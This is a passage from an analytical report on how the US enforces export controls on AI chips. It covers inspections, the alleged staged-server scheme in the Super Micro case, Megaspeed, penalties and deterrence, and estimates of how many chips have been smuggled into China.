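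Russia-related checks are a crude benchmark. They grew 2.9-fold between the two years, and many took place in countries that were not blocking inspectors. If checks in China and Hong Kong had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 179 in 2023, 59 fewer than the recorded number. The policy or some other local cause could account for that difference. This comparison probably attributes too much of the increase to causes other than the policy, because Russia was a special priority that year. However, the figures for China count checks that BIS approved, and some of those never happened.

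The number then fell to 174 in 2024, although the policy was still in force. A backlog would explain both the rise and the fall. If Beijing had held up dozens of visits before 2023 and then allowed them all at once, the count would have risen sharply and then settled at a lower level. In that case the policy may well have worked, but the 2023 figure would exaggerate its lasting effect.

The annual totals can't show whether the threat to companies produced most of the rise in checks, and there is no good evidence yet that it did. Separate monthly figures for mainland China and Hong Kong would be a better test, because the policy should have mattered most on the mainland, where the government was the obstacle. If checks rose as much in Hong Kong, staff, travel and the war in Ukraine would be more likely causes.

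Even if a policy gets officers into every site, what they learn there depends on whether the goods they are shown are the ones the exporter shipped.

### The staged servers in the Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men connected with Super Micro Computer, a California maker of AI servers. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

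Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to break export controls, smuggle goods and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pleaded guilty under a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme.

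By pleading guilty, Sun admitted joining a conspiracy to send servers to China illegally. News reports of his plea do not list the facts he admitted in court, and the plea proves nothing against Liaw or Chang. The rest of the account consists of prosecutors' allegations.

*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, describes how a company in South-East Asia, called Company-1, ordered servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The prosecutors quantify the diversion only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went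 to China, though some news reports treat the whole $2.5 billion as diverted.

Super Micro's own compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of controlling the auditors' access, arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

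For the audits, the conspirators allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of the real machines. Super Micro's auditors visited a rented warehouse full of them in August 2025. BIS arranged a post-shipment verification for December, and the conspirators allegedly reused some of the replicas for it. Before the officer arrived, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked them, used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers, stuck these on the replicas and their boxes, and repacked everything. Security cameras filmed this, and the Justice Department has released stills. Sun then allegedly made false statements to the officer about servers that were already in China.

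A replica server with the right sticker will satisfy an inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels, but it won't start when switched on. Claiming that the servers were stored in a warehouse helped the conspirators because nobody expects a boxed server to be running. An officer with one day to check thousands of boxes could open a few at random, but a careful smuggler would keep some real machines near the door.

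Both visits also came late. The $510 million worth of servers left in April and May, about three months before the company's audit and seven months before the BIS inspection. Recognizing the replicas at either visit could not have brought those servers back, though doing so at the audit in August might still have stopped later orders.

The case supports what the audit experiment in Gujarat found about auditors who depend on the firms they inspect. Some people at Super Micro noticed that something was wrong and tried to stop the shipments. If the allegations are true, colleagues with an interest in the sales overruled them and influenced who did the auditing.

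### What exposed the scheme

Prosecutors have not said publicly what first led them to the scheme, who owned the cameras, when investigators obtained the footage or whether the officer in December believed the display. Without this information, it is difficult to tell whether the inspection failed.

The officer may have noticed something odd and asked for the footage afterwards, in which case the check worked, though late. Investigators may instead have suspected Company-1 beforehand and used the visit to gather evidence. Or the officer may have left satisfied, and the case may have come from an informant, a bank or the compliance team's earlier doubts. The indictment followed about three months after the inspection, much faster than the usual four to five years, which makes it likely, though not certain, that somebody had been investigating before December.

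An inspection can help a prosecution even when the officer is fooled. To pass it, the conspirators have to buy replicas, move labels and lie to a federal official, and each act leaves evidence that they knew the sale was illegal. Without the inspection, a defendant could more easily claim that the customer had misled them. An inspection that is likely to miss the diversion can therefore still be worth making if someone investigates later.

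Staging weakens deterrence, and rough arithmetic indicates by how much. Suppose, using invented figures, that BIS has a 30 per cent chance of visiting a dishonest buyer and that a visit exposes staged goods half the time. A specialist then opens a lead in 82 per cent of cases, as happened with 31 of the 38 unfavourable checks in the May audit. The chance of an investigation is 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.82, or about 12 per cent. Even if every investigation ended in punishment and the loss of the goods, the penalty would have to be more than seven times the gain to deter the buyer. If every exposed case led to an investigation, that multiple would fall to 5.7. If instead every visit exposed staged goods, it would fall to about three. On these assumptions, BIS would gain more from making inspections harder to fool than from improving follow-up.

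In a similar case, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry announced on 13 November 2026 that it was investigating false declarations in server purchases, and said Super Micro had offered only limited cooperation. The company replied that it had been responsive, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

Prosecutors in Taiwan say that in one case, suppliers' staff were supposed to inspect the site before approving any order of more than eight servers. Focus Taiwan reported that the defendants allegedly ordered 130 in the name of a telecoms company that lacked the electricity and bandwidth to run them, and hid this from Nvidia. Because a site's power supply is harder to fake than a label, an inspector who compares the buyer's electricity contract with its order can spot an impossible purchase before anything ships, rather than finding replicas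 seven months later.

### Boxes at Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, is the other large buyer that BIS is known to have visited. Tayyar's *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic account of a New York Times investigation, describes the visit. In September 2024 a BIS official went to a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia because the company's purchases looked suspiciously large. The Nvidia equipment there was still in its original boxes. Three people familiar with the inspection said American officials feared someone would ship it elsewhere afterwards. The officials also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence.

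Nobody has publicly confirmed that any chips left the site after the visit. But the officials' worry was reasonable, because an officer who finds the declared goods in sealed boxes has found no violation, and boxed servers are easier to move than installed ones. Varas and colleagues recommended an inspection-free period after some visits, but that would be a mistake here because the risk with boxed servers is greatest in the days just after the officer leaves. A second visit a week later would be more useful than one the following year.

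After the visit, the officials took their concerns to Nvidia and to the authorities in Singapore and Malaysia. Nvidia maintained there was no evidence that its chips were being smuggled to China. BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 26 months after the inspection.

Mediafax's *Afaceri de 13,3 miliarde de dolari cu tehnologie Nvidia*, a Romanian summary of a Reuters investigation, describes 110 of Megaspeed's contracts, orders and financing agreements from 2024 and 2025, covering $13.3 billion worth of Nvidia technology. One $1.52 billion order was for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The documents do not prove that anyone shipped equipment to China illegally or that Chinese firms used the chips remotely. Megaspeed has denied breaking the law.

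Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip that includes the H100), and Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 of them in its own count. The other 50,000 or so are not necessarily missing, since some may have arrived after the count and others may have been in transit or at sites Nvidia had not covered. But the gap is large enough to give BIS good reason to ask where they are, and the answer would need to include serial numbers.

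Megaspeed responded in a statement on 12 November 2026 that it had cooperated with BIS inspections and hired an American law firm to count its GPUs and review its compliance, according to Mohan in *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips*. A count by a firm that Megaspeed chose and pays is better than none, but it would be more credible if BIS or an independent auditor repeated part of it without notice.

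### A serial number in a loan file

The clearest public trace of Blackwell hardware in China came from a bank loan. Shanghai Shuoyao, a company that borrowed 96 million yuan (about $14 million), put up a GB300 rack as security. Such a rack holds 72 Blackwell chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. The lender's filings gave its serial number. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reported that Bloomberg's reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had made the rack. It was at a Shanghai data centre with links to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Exporting such hardware to China has always required a US licence.

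Bloomberg did not establish how the rack got there and has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026).

The serial number was probably accurate because a lender wants to be able to find and seize the particular rack it lent against, which gives the borrower a reason to identify it correctly. A buyer hiding a diversion from an export control officer has a reason to misidentify the rack, and prosecutors say some have used a hair dryer to tamper with serial number labels. Loan registers, insurance policies and warranty claims may therefore expose diverted servers that a visit to the declared buyer would miss. These records also cover machines in China that American officers are unlikely to see.

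Bloomberg asked Gigabyte who had first bought the rack and when, but Gigabyte declined to answer, citing company policy. Without a record linking each serial number to its first buyer, an investigator who finds a rack in Shanghai can't tell which distributor to visit next.

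## Prosecutions, fines and lost export privileges

Evidence of a diversion discourages other smugglers only if a penalty follows. American law allows heavy penalties for breaking export controls, mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Prosecutors can add charges of smuggling, conspiracy and money laundering.

### The penalties in force

| Penalty | Who decides | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
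| Prison | Criminal court | 20 years per ECRA violation, 10 for smuggling goods out of the country, 20 for money laundering |
| Criminal fine | Criminal court | $1 million per ECRA violation, or twice the gain or loss from the crime |
| Forfeiture | Criminal court | The goods and the proceeds |
| Civil fine | BIS | About $374,000 per violation or twice the transaction's value, whichever is larger |
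| Denial order | BIS | 10 years after a conviction; usually 180 days, renewable, in an emergency |
| Entity List | Committee of several departments | No fixed end |
| Revoked licence | BIS | The rest of the licence's term |

*AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, compares the $374,000 limit with one of about $1.2 million for illegal arms exports. David Peters, the head of enforcement at BIS, has asked Congress to close that gap. The gap matters less than it seems for AI chips, because the maximum fine is already twice the transaction's value for any sale above $187,000. Prosecutors describe one order of 27 servers with H100 chips that cost about $7.6 million, or $281,000 per server. BIS could fine a company up to $563,000 for diverting one such server and $15.2 million for all 27. At that price, a fixed limit of $1.2 million would raise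 the maximum only for sales of one or two servers.

### What the government has to prove

BIS can fine a company for exporting without a required licence even if the company did not know it needed one. Coastal PVA Technology, a Californian firm, sold brushes used in chipmaking to SMIC, a Chinese chip manufacturer on the Entity List. A senior executive said Coastal had not known the sales were illegal, according to the research company Kharon, but Coastal still settled for more than $1.5 million.

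Sellers are harder to punish when a buyer diverts chips through a third country. Until November 2026, a company did not need a licence to ship H100 servers to most buyers in Thailand. If the buyer then sent them to China, BIS generally had to show that the seller had "knowledge" of the plan. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that the buyer will divert the chips, which BIS can infer if the seller consciously disregards what it knows or deliberately avoids finding out. A seller therefore can't protect itself by asking no questions about a customer that has no data centre.

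The November rule makes some of these cases easier to prove because most shipments to Thailand and Malaysia now need a licence. BIS can therefore penalise an unlicensed sale to either country without tracing the servers to China.

A criminal conviction under ECRA requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about gun sales, the Supreme Court held that this normally means the defendant must have known the conduct was unlawful, but need not have known which law forbade it. Prosecutors therefore look for messages that show what a defendant understood. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a March 2024 exchange between Matthew Kelly, a marketing executive in New York, and his business partner Stanley Zheng. Kelly allegedly drafted a pitch for partners who could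 move Nvidia chips to China. Zheng allegedly told him to delete every mention of China because it would draw the US government's attention to an embargo violation, and added that nobody could use mere talk as evidence against them.

A careful smuggler would not write such a message. Without one, the government may be able to prove enough for a civil fine but not a prison sentence. A civil fine does little to deter a shell company with no assets.

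### The chip cases so far

The table leaves out the Super Micro case. Most of its details come from Gerut and from Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. The delay runs from the alleged start of the scheme to the charges.

| Case | Alleged conduct | Charged | Delay | Value | Reported outcome | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | Oct 2022–Jul 2025 | Aug 2025 | 33 months | About $1m from one Chinese company, plus other payments | Two charged; probably one sentence of a year and a day | First lead not public; failed end-use check in Singapore |
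| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | From Nov 2023 | Oct–Dec 2025 | 23–25 months | At least $160m of chips | One guilty plea; trial of two others postponed in June 2026 | Seizure and undercover agent |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | Sep 2023–Nov 2025 | Nov 2025 | 26 months | Nearly $4m in payments from China | Four charged | First lead not public; agents stopped two shipments |
| English, Kelly and Zheng | From May 2023 | Mar 2026 | 34 months | $170m order, which failed | Three charged | First lead not public; a company's compliance controls stopped the order |
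| Greg Lui, California | 2023–24 | Sep 2026 | 33–45 months | More than $300m of servers | Arrested 1 Oct 2026 | First lead not public; bank records and emails |
| B300 servers, Taiwan | Dates not reported | Aug or Sep 2026 | Unknown | 130 servers, 74 of which allegedly reached China | Nine charged | First lead not public |

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* dates the Taiwanese indictment to 24 August, while Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* places it in September. Nvidia began shipping the B300 in 2025, so the delay before the indictment was probably well under two years.

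The cases involve similar methods of concealment. Alan Hao Hsu, who has pleaded guilty in Operation Gatekeeper, ordered 300 circuit boards carrying 800 H100 and 1,600 H200 chips from Lenovo for $55.6 million, according to The Wire China. He told Lenovo the boards were for an AI company in Thailand. Others in the alleged network replaced Nvidia's labels with an invented brand's and declared the chips as "adapters". Janford presented itself as an estate agency, though prosecutors say it never completed a property deal.

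Lui, who owned a computer company near Los Angeles, allegedly told manufacturers that his customers were in Malaysia and Singapore. A packing list showed the 27 H100 servers going to Kuala Lumpur. But soon afterwards one of his alleged partners emailed a Malaysian official to say that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) includes an FBI allegation that Lui sold to the Chinese government itself. If so, an American court was unlikely to punish the final buyer.

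The smugglers could be caught in several ways, some of which did not depend on the government. Agents in the Gatekeeper investigation seized a shipment in Atlanta in February 2025 and placed an undercover officer in a New Jersey warehouse, according to CyberScoop. In the case against Kelly, Zheng and Tommy Shad English, one company's compliance controls blocked an order for 750 servers, and a second order for 500 also failed. In Singapore, police investigated server sales after an anonymous tip, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025.

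A seller that refuses an order prevents the diversion without needing proof of a crime. But the smuggler can then try another seller, as English's group allegedly did, unless the first seller warns the others or BIS.

### What survives a delay of almost three years

In the five American cases in the table, the median delay between the alleged start of the scheme and the charges was 33 months. The true figure is probably higher, because the table can't include schemes that haven't been charged yet. The delay can be shorter for individual shipments. The Janford defendants allegedly sent 400 A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025, 10 to 13 months before the charges.

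Delay alone weakens a penalty moderately. To someone who discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, a loss 33 months away counts for 77 per cent as much as the same loss today. At 30 per cent a year, it counts for 49 per cent as much. The delayed penalty would have to be about 1.3 times as large in the first case, or twice as large in the second, to have the same effect as an immediate one.

The smuggler's earnings in the meantime matter more. Lui's company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping firms in 2024 alone, according to prosecutors. Someone who makes $100,000 a month for 33 months can weigh $3.3 million, rather than $100,000, against the risk of one prosecution. Forfeiture can recover that money only if authorities can still reach it. By then, it is usually too late to take away the buyer's gain as well. Even if officers could recover a chip after 33 months,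 one with a useful life of four years would have only 15 months left.

Publicity also came late. The earliest charges in the table date from August 2025, almost 34 months after the controls began, so smugglers had few examples to learn from before then. The Janford conspiracy allegedly continued for three months after the ALX arrests. The Lui conspiracy allegedly lasted until at least mid-August 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, though the shipments prosecutors describe took place in 2023 and 2024. News of the earlier arrests evidently did not make these people stop. But they were already involved, and anyone the arrests deterred from starting would not appear in court records.

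Even after three years, prosecution probably deters people with a home or business in the United States, but buyers in China can hire another middleman. The defendants in the ALX case set up their company 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips, which suggests that new middlemen can appear quickly once a control makes smuggling profitable.

### From charge to sentence

On 12 June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The person sentenced was probably one of the ALX defendants, whom prosecutors had charged in the same district. Federal prisoners can earn time off for good behaviour only if their sentence is longer than a year, so a year and a day usually means about ten months in prison. Even the full term is about a twentieth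 of the 20-year maximum under ECRA.

Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and his company a fine of up to twice its gain, according to FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked 'Operation Gatekeeper' broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*. These maximums are a poor guide to the penalty a smuggler should expect. But one short prison sentence is too little evidence to estimate an average, and the largest cases have not reached sentencing.

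A change in policy has complicated the Gatekeeper trial. Hours after the Justice Department announced the charges in December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Defence lawyers argued that records of his discussions with Nvidia and China might help prove their client innocent. In June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished White House material and indicated he would dismiss the case if they refused, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reported that he withdrew the order on 15 June but postponed the trial.

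Prosecutors say the defendants had no licence at the time, which is a strong legal answer. The effect on deterrence is harder to judge, because smugglers may take the controls less seriously if the government starts licensing the same chips, but licensed sales also give Chinese buyers less reason to pay smugglers.

EconoTimes also reports that a judge excluded key evidence in one of five American cases, but it doesn't identify the case or the evidence. Judge Hoyt's order does not match that description, because it concerned documents that the defence could see before trial, not evidence for the jury. Until someone identifies the ruling, the report isn't a good reason to think the smuggling cases are weak.

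### Fines on companies

The largest fines have gone to established companies, which can pay them. Gerut counts nearly $420 million in BIS penalties and forfeitures for illegally transferring semiconductor technology to China in the year to May 2026. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, and the software company Cadence account for about $392 million (93 per cent) of that. Neither case involved diverted AI chips.

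The hard drive maker Seagate agreed in April 2023 to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than 7.4 million drives, worth over $1.1 billion, without a licence. Seagate's two main competitors had stopped supplying Huawei when BIS widened its rules in August 2020. BIS estimated that the fine was more than twice Seagate's net profit from the sales. If a company can keep its profit and the fine is twice that profit, the fine will deter it only if it thinks it is more likely than not to be fined. Seagate could also pay in instalments of $15 million a quarter over five years, which at 8 per cent interest were worth about $245 million when it signed.

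Applied Materials settled with BIS for $252 million in February 2026. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the $126 million value of its shipments to SMIC. BIS had told Applied in September 2020 that some sales to SMIC needed a licence. Applied feared that waiting for one would put $1 billion a year in business at risk, according to Kharon. It partly assembled the machines in the United States and finished them in South Korea, wrongly believing that this made them foreign products outside the rules.

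The fine was large relative to the sales involved but less than 1 per cent of the company's annual revenue of about $28 billion. A lawyer interviewed by Kharon thought BIS had chosen the maximum partly because large companies ignore small penalties. According to Alvarez & Marsal, the settlement also required Applied to dismiss the compliance staff responsible, so it penalised individuals as well as shareholders.

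A large fine can lead other companies to read the rules more cautiously, even if the fined company had made a mistake. But it has little relevance to a broker who already knows the sale is illegal. Delay is also a problem in cases against large companies. Cadence committed its violations between 2015 and 2020 and settled in 2025. BIS has asked Congress to extend the time limit for bringing cases from five years to ten. That would let it punish more old violations, but it would also let investigators take longer.

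### The ZTE denial order and its reversal

ZTE, a Chinese manufacturer of phones and network equipment, shows how much harm a denial order can do. In March 2017 it admitted sending American equipment to Iran and accepted penalties of about $1.19 billion. BIS also imposed a seven-year denial order but suspended it on the condition that ZTE kept to the settlement. ZTE then falsely told BIS that it had disciplined employees involved in the scheme, most of whom had received full bonuses.

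BIS activated the order on 15 April 2018. ZTE relied on American chips and software, and within four weeks it announced that its main operations had stopped. On 13 May President Trump wrote that too many Chinese jobs were at stake and that he was working with President Xi to get ZTE back into business. In June, BIS agreed to replace the order with a $1 billion penalty, another $400 million held in escrow, a new board and senior management, and ten years of outside compliance monitors. It lifted the order on 13 July, after 89 days. The Senate voted to restore the order, but Congress dropped the provision from the final bill.

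The order was effective because ZTE could not quickly replace its American suppliers. But it also threatened those suppliers' sales and became an issue in talks between the American and Chinese governments, which made it hard to keep in place for the full seven years. A company that is equally important to its government may now expect to negotiate its way out of a ban. Even so, the settlement that replaced the ban cost ZTE about as much as its first one.

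A denial order can deter a distributor with a genuine business, but a front company loses almost nothing under one. BIS could also suspend the order and activate it if the company breaks the settlement, as it did with ZTE. ZTE also had to accept outside monitors, which are closer to continuous enforcement.

### Authorisations withdrawn for policy reasons

The three facilities in China that BIS removed from its validated end-user programme at the end of 2025 belonged to Korean chipmakers. Samsung owned one and SK Hynix owned two, including a factory in Dalian it had bought from Intel. The programme had covered their purchases of American chipmaking equipment. BIS also withdrew the authorisation of the Taiwanese company TSMC's factory in Nanjing, effective the same date.

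BIS did not accuse any of these companies of a violation. It said the programme put American manufacturers at a disadvantage by giving their foreign competitors a privilege they lacked. It planned to grant licences for running the existing factories but not for expanding or modernising them. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC then received annual licences for 2026.

The Commerce Department's 2024 revocation of some of Intel's and Qualcomm's licences to supply Huawei was also a policy decision, which tightened restrictions on Huawei rather than punishing the two suppliers. Neither set of revocations is evidence of how well losing a licence deters violations.

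Such decisions may even weaken the threat, because a company has less reason to comply if policy can end its authorisation regardless of its conduct. Annual licences do give BIS a regular opportunity to reward compliance, provided it bases renewals on the company's record.

### Whether fines should be much larger

At a congressional hearing in February 2026, Representative Keith Self argued that current fines may not deter misconduct. Peters agreed and suggested that penalties could start at four times the value of the unlawful transaction or go "dramatically higher", according to New Kerala's *US Warns of AI Chip Smuggling Fueling China's Military AI Ambitions* (2026). Peters has also complained that companies treat BIS penalties as "a mere cost of doing business".

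The deterrence inequality supports larger fines. Suppose a company's profit is half of a sale's value, and it keeps that profit even if it is punished. A fine of twice the sale's value then deters the company if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 25 per cent. A fine of four times the value lowers that threshold to 12.5 per cent. As Becker argued, raising the fine may also be cheaper than raising the chance of punishment.

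The proposal works only if the offender can pay. A fine of four times the value of Lui's alleged shipments would be at least $1.2 billion, which his company could hardly pay. Applied would have paid $504 million instead of $252 million, still under 2 per cent of its annual revenue. The proposal would therefore mainly affect established manufacturers, distributors and data centres.

Peters warned that higher penalties should not discourage companies from reporting their own violations. The Justice Department now presumes that it will not prosecute a company that voluntarily discloses a violation, cooperates fully and fixes the problem. BIS can still impose a civil fine on a company that discloses a violation, but it reduces the amount.

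The effect of higher fines on disclosure depends on whether companies that report violations also pay them. Suppose a company discovers that it made an illegal $10 million sale, for which BIS would fine it $20 million, or half that if it reports the sale. If BIS has a 30 per cent chance of discovering the sale anyway, the expected fine is $6 million if the company keeps quiet and $10 million if it reports. Doubling both fines raises these amounts to $12 million and $20 million, so keeping quiet is still cheaper. But if BIS doubles the fine only for companies that do not report, keeping quiet costs $12 million on average and reporting still costs $10 million. A higher maximum fine could therefore encourage disclosure if Congress or BIS kept fines for companies that report at their present level.

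Companies may also refuse lawful customers to avoid the risk of a fine. Consider a distributor that makes a 5 per cent profit on a $10 million order, or $500,000. If being punished for a diversion would cost it $40 million, it should refuse the order once it thinks the chance of that exceeds 1.25 per cent. With a fine of $20 million, the threshold would be 2.5 per cent. New data-centre operators in Malaysia or Thailand might be unable to buy chips because they have no track record, even though almost all of them are honest.

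Officials said that Nvidia should have questioned a Thai customer whose orders seemed too large for its facilities. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country was an opportunity and not "a 'red flag' to be feared", according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Nvidia profits from such orders, but new companies do often buy equipment before their buildings are ready. Reserving the fourfold fine for violations that BIS can show were knowing would reduce the risk to honest sellers and leave lower fines for paperwork errors and honest mistakes about the law.

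### Nvidia's argument that smuggling does not pay

After Lui's arrest, Nvidia called smuggling "a losing proposition — legally, economically and technically". It says its own checks have led to prosecutions and that it does not service or support diverted systems. Maruccia reports in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that a spokesman had argued after the Janford charges that data centres are too complex to build reliably from smuggled parts.

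Smuggling ended badly for the people in court, but prosecutions can't show that it fails on average, because successful smugglers aren't prosecuted. Kelly allegedly described the business as "lucrative", with millions in profit on each order, though the two orders that prosecutors describe both failed. Greg Thomas, whose company monitors the grey market in chips, told Gerut that "the money is just too good". Both men had reasons to make smuggling sound profitable, since Kelly was allegedly recruiting partners and Thomas sells monitoring. Nvidia also has an interest in the question, because it has lobbied for looser controls and would have to pay for stricter checks.

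The technical argument is more convincing for the newest equipment. A GB300 rack needs liquid cooling and specialised maintenance, so a lack of official support could leave an expensive machine idle. An eight-chip H100 server is easier to install and repair, so a buyer loses less by giving up Nvidia's support, especially if local repairs are available. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing banned Nvidia chips.

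## Estimates of how many chips still reach China

Nobody counts smuggled chips as they cross a border, so every estimate of the total starts from publicly known cases and adds a guess about the rest. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, which express the power of different chips as a number of Nvidia H100s. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

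### Counting from both ends

Every chip smuggled into China leaves a lawful supply chain and reaches a buyer there, so Epoch AI estimated the number of chips at both points.

The diversion-side estimate starts with 12 cases from indictments and press reports, in which about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, were allegedly diverted or went missing. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for 89 per cent of that total. Because both cases are uncertain, the model varies the diverted share of the $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers between half and all, and the number of chips diverted through Megaspeed between zero and the 50,000 that Nvidia did not find. It then subtracts about 20 per cent for false or exaggerated reports and divides by the share of all smuggling that has come to light. The median result is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

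The model estimates resales by multiplying the number of vendors in China by the chips each sells in a year. American newspapers had found roughly 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, and the model allows for 38 to 150 that year and 20 to 200 in 2025. Each vendor normally sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints for 2024 are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips per vendor, which gives 120,000 chips. Allowing 18 per cent for buyers who arrange their own imports raises the figure to about 145,000. The full calculation for both years has a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

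Counting vendors is an unreliable way to estimate how many chips reach China, because many people who offer servers don't have any. *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), followed a middleman who went to a Shenzhen hotel to meet a server owner who was supposed to be staying there. He found 40 or 50 people waiting, all middlemen like him, and after two months he had not completed a sale. Several middlemen may be offering the same server, but the largest suppliers may have regular customers and no need to advertise, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

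Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion estimate. This narrows the range, which is justified only if the two estimates go wrong for different reasons. But both rely partly on the same press reports, and five of the 12 cases appear in both, so the range should probably be wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### The detection rate

The most important number for estimating diversion is the share of smuggling that has been detected. Epoch AI used a median of about 25 per cent, influenced by estimates that authorities detect 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. It chose a rate higher than those for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier deliveries.

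A median of 530,000 at a detection rate of 24.5 per cent implies that roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents were both reported and real. Holding that number fixed shows how much depends on the rate:

| Share of smuggling that came to light | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300,000 |
| 24.5% | 530,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
| 80% | 160,000 |

The study's main text gives the range for this rate as 10 to 80 per cent, but a note gives it as 10 to 60 per cent. The model probably used the note's range, since the note's median of 24.5 per cent is the midpoint of 10 and 60 on a logarithmic scale (the square root of 10 × 60). The midpoint of 10 and 80 would be about 28. The discrepancy affects only the low end of the estimate.

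Tax authorities can estimate how much evasion they miss by auditing a random sample of taxpayers. BIS can't do the same for chips, because it checks shipments that look suspicious. Until somebody checks a random sample of exported servers, estimates of the detection rate will be guesses based on other crimes.

### How independent the other estimates are

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the first widely used estimate for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It models two routes, one through shell companies that buy small lots from resellers and one through real cloud companies that buy large volumes as a front and send part of them on. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk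 later extended the estimate to 2025. Epoch AI dates his work to April 2025, probably by mistake, because it builds on the CNAS figures published that June.

The medians below come from the comparison in the Epoch study, which recalculated them and so differs slightly from the CNAS summary.

| | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100-equivalents, 2024 | H100-equivalents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | – | 103,000 | – |
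| ChinaTalk | – | 216,000 | – | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 159,000 | 480,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two thirds between 2024 and 2025, but that their computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, tripled because smugglers moved to newer chips. A B200 counts as roughly 2.5 H100s and an older A100 as about a third of one. Much of the difference between Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates also comes from the mix of chips, since Zakaria assumed fewer of the newest ones.

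The three estimates do not independently confirm each other, because all three rely on CNAS's work. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and the Epoch model took its vendor counts and volumes from CNAS. An error in how CNAS read the 2024 press reports would affect all three.

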